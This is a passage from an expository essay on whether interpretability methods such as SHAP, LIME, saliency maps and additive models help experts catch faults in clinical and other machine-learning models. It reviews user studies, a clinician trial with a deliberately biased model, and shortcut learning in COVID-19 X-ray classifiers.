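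### Checking an explanation against the model

For a narrow question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: change the input many times and see what the model does. They derive how often this detects that a model is sensitive to a feature:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

n is the number of predictions, δ is how far the feature moves, ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, and L is the limit on how steeply the output can change. The method never gives a false positive. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it detects sensitivity to a single feature 92% of the time using five predictions. For ten features that change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, it needs about 20,000 predictions to reach 90%. A hospital could still compute that many for a model that uses tabular data.

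There is a good case for using explanations to suggest faults that developers can then test. If LIME lists "Posting" as a reason for a prediction, a developer can delete the word from a few hundred posts and count how many predictions change. Weld similarly suggests making explanations interactive, so that users can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. An explanation that lists only sensible features gives the user nothing to test, and it is weak evidence that the model has no faults. People can also manipulate explanations, so a reassuring one from somebody who wants the model approved deserves particular caution.

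Direct tests can also miss faults. If a model relies on a patient's inhaler use instead of their asthma entry, changing that entry from yes to no has no effect on the prediction, and the reviewer might conclude that the asthma fault is absent. The reviewer has to change both entries together to detect it.

### SHAP in two hospital studies from 2026

Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, trained several models on the records of 51,598 intensive-care patients. The models use age, sex and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict death later in the hospital stay. XGBoost, an ensemble of boosted trees, had the highest AUC, 0.803, compared with 0.728 for logistic regression. The researchers did not try an EBM, and they say SHAP makes the system interpretable.

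Karim and colleagues report the average size of each feature's SHAP values, which is largest for mean breathing rate (0.35), followed by age (0.27). They also plot SHAP values against age and show the features' contributions to the predictions for two patients. They judge the patterns clinically plausible, but they don't report that any clinician reviewed the explanations, and they say they did not test whether SHAP affects doctors' confidence or decisions.

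A review might have started with the blood-pressure features, which were missing for at least 11% of patients. The researchers filled the gaps with the median, which could have created a false dip in risk like the one Chen and colleagues found. A ranking can't show such a dip because it reduces each feature to one number, and age is the only feature the paper plots SHAP values against. Age's rank is also uncertain. The model receives both age and its square, which give an ensemble of trees the same information, so SHAP may have divided the credit between them, and age could matter more than mean breathing rate.

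*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) used 415,231 hospital admissions to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Adisa computed SHAP values for all 62,285 test cases with a method that is exact and fast for ensembles of trees. Of the 26 features, the number of admissions in the previous year had the largest average contribution, at 0.085, followed by the number of medicines, at 0.020. The explanations are for a LightGBM model with an AUC of 0.689, while the paper's main accuracy result, 0.696, comes from an XGBoost model.

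Adisa calls the explanations clinically actionable and proposes showing the largest contributions to each patient's prediction alongside suggested interventions, such as a medication review. SHAP values don't support this use, because a large contribution from the number of medicines doesn't show that stopping one would keep the patient out of hospital.

This paper doesn't report a review by clinicians either. As an example of an explanation, Adisa describes a patient whom the system flags for high creatinine and the hospital then refers to a kidney specialist. The dataset contained no laboratory results, so creatinine was not among the model's inputs and the system as tested could not have produced that explanation.

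## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

A faithful explanation of a faulty model is useful only if the reader notices the fault. Researchers have tested this with two tasks, which papers often conflate. In case-level error detection, a person decides whether to follow a single prediction, as a doctor does at the bedside. In model-level error detection, a person decides whether a model is fit for use, as a reviewer does before release.

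A fault that stands out when someone reviews a model's terms can be almost invisible when someone checks a single prediction. The asthma term in the pneumonia model lowers the log odds of death by about 0.2, so a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10% gets about 8%. A doctor who sees only the 8% has little reason to object to it, while a reviewer who sees the negative term can tell that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death.

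### Wolves in the snow

The best-known positive result concerns a whole model and comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

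Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Two answers were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

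| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment had no control group, and some students might have found the fault by looking at the photographs a second time. Nearly half had suspected the background before seeing any explanation, because both mistakes pointed to it. This kind of fault is also especially easy to catch, since anyone can see that snow isn't part of the animal. Even so, three students still trusted the classifier and only two failed to name the background, so at least one student named it and trusted the classifier anyway.

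### Choosing and cleaning a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two larger tests with the classifier that relied on newsgroup headers to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out score would have picked the worse classifier.

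The researchers recruited people online who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning, 100 for each explanation method. Participants saw six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six posts, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. They were good at picking the better classifier with every method, and best with LIME when a program chose the posts.

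That program deals with a problem every reviewer has, which is that nobody can read thousands of explanations. It gives each word j an importance based on its weights w in the explanations of all posts i:

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ| )

The program then looks for the small set of posts whose explanations together cover the most important words. A word that matters in many posts gets high importance, so the program finds common shortcuts quickly but may leave out one that affects only a few cases.

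In the other test, people marked words to delete from the worse classifier, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages. This is strong evidence that explanations can help people improve a model, because the researchers measured success on data from a different source rather than by participants' opinions. But the task suited the participants, who could easily recognise header words as irrelevant. In the choice test, participants also had two models to compare, whereas a hospital usually has one and must decide whether it is good enough.

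The paper's simulations are weaker evidence because the simulated users recognise every irrelevant feature as soon as it appears in an explanation. Later experiments tested whether real people do so.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave each of eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six used InterpretML's graphs of an additive model, and five used SHAP with an ensemble of boosted trees. Both models were about 90% accurate. The researchers had interviewed other data scientists about common problems in their work and built six of these problems into the task, mostly by altering the data.

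| Problem | Found by |
| --- | --- |
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different codings | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

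Most participants found the last two, but a data scientist can recognise these from general experience without reading a graph. The other four are faults in individual features, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers asked about the affected features by name and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. In an open review of dozens of graphs, nobody would tell reviewers which features to question.

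The filled-in ages are the same kind of fault Chen and colleagues found in the P/F ratio. These ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at age 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the real displays, and the rest saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false displays were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated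 the model favourably.

Few participants understood the displays. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis on the graph of a single feature, and nearly half misunderstood it completely. Users of the additive model read their displays more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less tiring. They also doubted the model more when the display was false. This supports glass-box models, though Caruana is a co-author of the study.

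People with more experience in machine learning and people who read the displays more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the link between experience and doubt about the model was weak (a correlation of −0.27). One person who worried about the spike in age had only two months of experience.

Everyone in these two studies had an interpretability tool, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse without it. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. If this result holds in other settings, a tool can make a review worse by making it feel finished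 sooner.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. The novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while efficiency and caution guided the experts. This fits the pattern in the 2020 survey, but it doesn't show that the experts catch more faults.

These participants were data specialists rather than experts in the model's subject. Most of the eleven people in the 2020 study hardly knew the census data. They lacked the kind of inside knowledge that exposed the clotting-test fault in Münster.

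### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The students in the husky test had a visible clue to the fault, but a reviewer usually has to find a shortcut without knowing what it looks like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with networks trained on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a false cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

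To make sure that a network really used the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many changed:

score = P( network predicts the class after adding the cue | it did not before )

They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps from both kinds of network, using a measure on which two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

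| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty network, tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps of the faulty network correctly highlight the tag. But the maps of the normal network also highlight it considerably, although that network ignores it. A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that the network uses it.

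Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that maps of ordinary images give no warning of the fault. This is less clear on their own scale, where scores between 0.2 and 0.4 count as weak similarity. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps do look different. But this difference is of little use to a reviewer who has only one network and doesn't know what its maps would look like without the fault. Ordinary images also have no tag for a map to highlight.

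The reviewer therefore needs to see images that contain the cue. If the cue appears in 5% of images and the reviewer looks at ten chosen at random, the chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 images. Even 60 images would not be enough for the blurred background, because none of the saliency maps reliably showed that a network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that there might be false cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

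- SmoothGrad, a saliency map
- TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that somebody has defined with example images
- a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The medians were:

| Display | Normal, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, warned |
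| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the cue, but the median ratings suggest that some may have helped slightly. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier as highly as the normal one. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower, which meant they were undecided rather than approving. The list of training images had no such benefit, because it lowered the rating of the normal classifier just as much.

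A reviewer's warning about a shortcut doesn't help much if the reviewer had to know about the shortcut in advance. Adebayo and colleagues write that in their 2020 work, some attribution methods and lists of training images could detect a shortcut, but only if it was already known. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can test for that directly, without an explanation, as the researchers did when they sorted their networks.

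*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* received a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022). The reply proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. A high score would not show that a person reading a method's output would notice the correlation.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

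The remaining experiments are about single predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The participants were not chosen for expertise in property.

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight features, with its formula shown or hidden. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for each test apartment, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the model was presented. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models priced them much too high.

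People who saw the formula with two features were better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistake less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels, had the same result.

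In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model. Those who could see its formula corrected the odd predictions better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. Comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups, but the result agrees with the approach of Gennatas and colleagues, who had clinicians estimate risks before seeing the data. The fourth experiment tested another remedy, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A program could give such a warning by comparing each case with the training data, even if the model is a black box.

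The formula may still help someone who reviews the model before release. A linear model adds the same amount for a bathroom however many bedrooms the apartment has. A reviewer who knows the property market could see from this that the model will misprice apartments with unusual layouts, and could test it on a few invented ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not ask participants to review the whole model, so their result doesn't show that transparency harms such a review.

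### Clinicians and a biased model

The most directly relevant medical trial is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (JAMA, 2023). Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes of the failure. A patient could have more than one.

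Every clinician judged two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's predictions. The model gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. The trial's registry record, as copied by the website Syfrah, lists three planted biases, and the researchers assigned each clinician to one of them:

| Affected diagnosis | When the biased model always gave a high score |
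| --- | --- |
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | Age 80 or over |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray |

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The clinicians did not know which kind of prediction they were seeing. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to also see explanations. For every score above 50, these clinicians saw a Grad-CAM heat map on the X-ray marking the regions that most affected the prediction.

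The researchers expected the biased predictions to harm the clinicians' accuracy and the heat maps to restore part of it. Accuracy is the share of all yes-or-no judgements that were correct:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
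| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The table averages over three diagnoses, but the bias affected only one, so the average understates the drop on that diagnosis. If the clinicians judged the other two as well as before, their accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 percentage points.

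With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore found no reliable benefit, though a modest one is still possible. Because the interval is so wide, the trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if heat maps restored about 7 of the 11.3 lost points. Most of the harm probably remained even with heat maps.

Some of the heat maps hinted at the bias by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the explanation for the heart-failure model highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). To use these hints, a clinician had to notice that the marked region lay outside the lungs or heart, infer that the model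 was reacting to age or weight, and disregard the score. The bias for COPD was probably harder to see, because a filter changes the appearance of the picture and a heat map can only mark places in it.

The trial tested only one kind of explanation, and the participants worked through written cases instead of treating patients. A sentence saying the score was high because of the patient's age might have worked better than a bright spot on a bone. Still, Grad-CAM is a common method, the participants were clinicians who treat such patients, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in skill. The result casts serious doubt on the idea behind the American exemption for some medical software, which is that doctors can catch a model's errors if they can review the basis of its recommendations.

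### When the advice is correct

Some studies report that explanations improve decisions, including *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Participants in that study saw only correct advice, which came from a mock-up rather than a working algorithm. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often improves their accuracy, so the study can't distinguish a useful explanation from one that is merely persuasive. The authors acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects and recommend studying it.

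*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and some of it might have come from practice or another look at the scan, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence. In the JAMA trial, heat maps likewise added only 1.5 percentage points to the benefit of the standard predictions.

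The review rated only 15.7% of its studies as having a low risk of bias, and several of these measured opinions rather than performance. In one, 118 non-experts understood counterfactual explanations better than two other kinds, and trusted and liked them more. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trustworthiness. The JAMA trial is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of safety, because trusting a biased model causes the harm.

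### What bedside trials mean for a review before release

Each clinician in the JAMA trial saw three biased predictions mixed with three standard ones. The bias was a pattern across patients, such as a high pneumonia score for everybody over 80, and three cases are too few to establish that. Before release, a reviewer can sort thousands of predictions by age and compare them with the diagnoses. This would expose the planted bias quickly, with or without heat maps, so the clinicians' failure doesn't mean that reviewers would fail too.

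Sorting the predictions works only if the recorded diagnoses are right. Jenna Wiens, another of the trial's researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn that women are at lower risk, and checking its predictions against the same records would make the mistake look correct. In an additive model, the reviewer would at least see a graph for sex and could ask why it shows a lower risk for women.

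The trial's results also make the review more important, because a fault that passes it is likely to affect patients. Biased predictions made clinicians considerably less accurate than they were without any AI, and the explanations did not reliably protect them. A hospital that accepts an imperfect model therefore can't rely on its doctors to overrule the bad predictions.

The participants in the experiments that test the review itself were students, members of the public and data practitioners, not specialists judging a model from their own field. The Münster team had that expertise, but no second team reviewed the same model without graphs. To test directly whether explanations help specialists catch errors, researchers could plant known faults in a clinical model, randomly assign specialists to review it with or without explanations, and count the faults each group found and the sound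 parts it wrongly rejected.

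## Why do errors that look plausible get past experts?

Reviewers can't check a model against known correct answers, so they compare it with their own beliefs and flag the conflicts. Because surprise is only loosely related to error, they miss faults that fit their beliefs and remove sound findings that don't. Ambrosino noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what he believed about asthma. If the program had instead exaggerated the danger of old age, he might well have missed it. In an experiment with planted faults, how well specialists did would probably depend on which faults the researchers chose.

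### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a model's 100 terms are faulty. Five of the faulty terms look odd to the reviewers, and so do 10 of the 90 sound ones. The reviewers flag 80% of the terms that surprise them and 5% of the rest. On average, this is the result:

| Terms | Number | Flagged | Left in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty and surprising | 5 | 4 | 1 |
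| Faulty and unsurprising | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Sound and surprising | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Sound and unsurprising | 80 | 4 | 76 |

The reviewers catch 4.25 of the 10 faults and flag 12 sound terms. If they delete everything they flag, they lose almost three sound terms for every faulty one. Of the 5.75 faults that remain, 4.75 look normal. The model now looks much cleaner than it is, because only 3 of its remaining terms (about 84) look odd, compared with 15 of 100 before the review.

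If s is the share of faults that surprise the reviewers, then

detection rate = 0.80 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s)

which is 42.5% when s is one half. More careful reading can raise the 0.80, but even reviewers who flagged every surprising term would catch only 5.25 of the 10 faults. To do much better, the team has to raise s, which depends on what the reviewers know. The dip in the clotting-test graph at Münster was a recognisable fault only to people who knew how the laboratory had changed its procedure.

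Nobody has measured s for a real clinical model. Some evidence suggests that the 5% should be low, because the Münster reviewers caught themselves inventing reasons for graphs they had no evidence for. Experts also don't always apply the knowledge they have. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists tried to pick out one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a skin condition, from three real ones. Senior dermatologists spotted it less often than residents, who were still in training. After the researchers revealed the answer, the experts could name biological inconsistencies in the picture, so they evidently knew enough to spot the fake but mostly hadn't. This is weak evidence about model review, because the test used a single AI-generated picture and judging a picture is a different task from judging a model.

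### Faults that the reviewers never see

The pneumonia project probably had a fault that nobody noticed because the readable model didn't show it. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana writes that the rule learner of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Some twenty years later, his team trained an additive model on the same records and first saw that a history of either appeared to lower the risk of death. He suspects that, as with asthma, this is because such patients reach care sooner and get more aggressive treatment.

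Caruana believes that the neural network had learned these patterns too. As with the asthma pattern, nobody reports having checked, but the inference is reasonable because the network was trained on the same records and could use every feature in them.

His statement about the rules is harder to assess. The 1997 rule sets each used most of the variables. Chest pain may have been one of the few left out, or it may have appeared only in rules that didn't show its effect. For example, an invented rule like "if over 80 with chest pain and very low blood pressure, then high risk" includes chest pain but doesn't show that such patients do better than similar patients without it.

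A rule learner adds a condition only when it improves a rule, while an additive model gives every feature a graph, however small its effect. If a pattern is missing from a set of rules, that is therefore weak evidence that it is missing from the data, and even weaker evidence that a different model trained on those data hasn't learned it. If the team had corrected only the asthma fault in the network and then deployed it, the network might have recommended sending home patients with heart disease.

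Additive models have similar gaps wherever a selection program has left out a pair of features or a whole feature, as happened with the feature for sex at Münster.

### Explanations that omit the objectionable part

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people would approve a model with a part they objected to if its explanation left that part out. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with American bail decisions. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should and should not use. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

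The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts that the students wanted. Because the model was itself a readable set of rules, the researchers could show it to some participants and show others one of three explanations of it. They told everyone how often the explanation agreed with the model and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Forty-one students took part, about ten for each version:

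| What participants saw | Race and gender mentioned | Jail and court record mentioned | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups were judging the same model. Only the students who saw race and gender in the rules spotted the fault, and the reasons the students wrote down confirm that this is what mattered to them. An explanation could leave out race and gender and still agree with the model at a high rate, because other facts in the records carry much of the same information. The researchers had also warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

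With groups this small, the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to one or two people, so it is weak evidence that mentioning the court record reassured anyone further. The gap between about 10% and 70% or more is too wide to be due to chance. The participants were students rather than judges, but they had named the forbidden features themselves and still approved a model that used them.

The six remaining students could explore several explanations and ask, for instance, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them would have deployed the model, which is encouraging, but with six people the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Exploring explanations also works best when reviewers already suspect a particular problem. The students knew to ask about race, but a doctor in the 1990s would have needed a reason to ask about chest pain.

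### The right place and the wrong cue

A saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction, so a radiologist who sees the lungs highlighted on a chest X-ray may feel reassured even if the network is reacting to the image's sharpness.

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and examined them. One training set, assembled in the usual way, combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The other set looked safer because all the images came from Spain's Valencia region,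 though partly from different hospitals and years.

DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports the AUC of networks trained on each set. Both scored above 0.99 on new images from their own sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other set. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The loss occurred with all ten network designs the team tried. It also persisted when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the image, so a mismatch between the labels doesn't explain it.

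Some of the saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. An expert who reviewed many of these maps would have found plenty to object to, so on this point the study supports inspection. But the groups that had developed such networks published only one to three maps each, according to DeGrave. If, say, 60% of a network's maps highlight only the lungs, three maps chosen at random will all look fine 22% of the time, but developers choosing which maps to publish can always pick three that look fine.

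DeGrave and colleagues edited images to confirm that the suspicious cues affected the network's predictions. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of a patient without the disease. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image and rose by 13.85 for the second, a rise that multiplies the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the first prediction as much and only four raised the second as much. These figures come from a single pair of images, but they leave little doubt that the marker influenced the network.

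The researchers also trained a program to make X-rays of healthy lungs look like COVID-19 cases and the reverse. It changed the markers and borders, but it also changed how opaque the lungs looked, as the real disease would. The networks may therefore have learned some true signs of disease as well as the shortcuts, which makes a map centred on the lungs even harder to interpret.

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a clearer case of a model relying on the wrong cue in the right place. Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. The heat maps matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but the researchers still found signs of bias from the dataset. Outlining the lungs may have made the maps more reassuring than was justified, if the second network had little else to look at.

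The cue in such a case could be a property of the whole picture. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes networks called detectives, each trained to respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Sharpness is visible in the lungs as well as the rest of the picture, so a network that used it could produce a map that highlights the lungs and that radiologists would accept.

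### Writing down expectations first

Experts can guard against explaining away a pattern by writing down what they expect before they see the graphs. For each feature, they might note whether the risk should rise or fall, by roughly how much, and where a jump would make sense. If the person in Kaur and colleagues' study who accepted the spike at age 38 had first sketched a smooth curve, they would have had a discrepancy to resolve.

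The closest evidence is indirect. Making an estimate first seemed to help in Gennatas and colleagues' study and in the apartment experiments, but experts didn't sketch a curve in either, and neither compared reviews with and without that first step.

The method also misses a faulty graph if it has the shape that the experts drew, because the match makes the graph look correct. In the worked example, experts who compared every term with a written expectation and flagged every conflict would still leave almost five faults in the model, and they would flag 14 sound terms instead of 12.

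A written list is probably more useful for finding omissions. An expert who has listed sex, race and heart disease as features that should or should not matter can check whether the graphs or explanations cover them. If sex is missing, someone has to find out whether the model ignores it or uses it through other features.

### Estimating how many faults remain

A team can plant faults in a copy of the model and count how many the reviewers find, but the result holds only for faults similar to the planted ones. In the worked example, reviewers would find about 80% of planted faults if all of them looked absurd. The team would then divide the 4.25 real faults found by 0.80 and conclude that the model had contained about 5.3 and that roughly one was left, when 5.75 would actually be left.

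To measure how often reviewers catch plausible faults, someone who knows the field but isn't one of the reviewers has to design faults that look reasonable, such as a risk that rises with age twice as fast as it should. Even twenty would be informative, because if the reviewers found none, the team could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 14% of such faults. The reviewers should not know how many faults to expect, since participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned about false cues were more suspicious of a faulty classifier. Afterwards, the team has to restore the altered terms and have someone review the originals, because nobody has judged them yet.

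Independent reviewers seem to offer another way to estimate the remaining faults. A method that biologists use to count wild animals multiplies the numbers found by two observers and divides by the number that both found. Suppose two reviewers with the same beliefs each examine the model in the worked example. Each finds 4.25 faults on average, and 3.2 of them are the same, so the estimate is

4.25 × 4.25 / 3.2 ≈ 5.6 faults in total

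Together the two reviewers have found 5.3 of the 10 faults, but the review looks almost complete because the method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. The reviewers agree largely because the same faults surprise them both. Agreement between experts with similar training is therefore weak evidence that they have found the plausible faults.

The second reviewer in this example finds only one fault that the first missed. If the second reviewer has special knowledge that makes two of the five plausible faults look odd, that number rises to about 2.5. A hospital that can pay for a second reviewer would do better to choose a laboratory technician or a database manager than another doctor from the same ward. That reviewer should judge the terms alone before any discussion, so that one person's confident explanation doesn't decide everyone's judgment.

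### Data from other hospitals

Testing a model on outside data helps catch plausible faults because the result doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The drop in the COVID-19 networks' scores from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 would have revealed a fault without any saliency maps. The drop doesn't show which cue is at fault, but it gives the team a reason to look.

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, on images from new hospitals. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over between their two datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both places, a network can score better at both by recognising men. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks'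 performance, so even the scores on images from new hospitals overstated how well the networks recognised the disease itself.

Confounding by treatment is especially likely to go undetected when a model is tested on records from another hospital. The pneumonia records already came from 78 hospitals, and records from a 79th would probably have contained the same asthma pattern.

Better data collection can prevent some of these faults. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every hospital contributing images should supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians should help identify possible confounders. If the proportions of positive and negative cases are similar across hospitals, a model can no longer infer the diagnosis from a marker that identifies the hospital.

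In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason why so few usable models came out of the first year of the pandemic, and warned that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. Its program checks a collection of X-rays before training and suggests a subset for people to inspect. They can then look for text or odd positioning in the images before a model learns to base plausible diagnoses on these features.

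### Pairs of generated images

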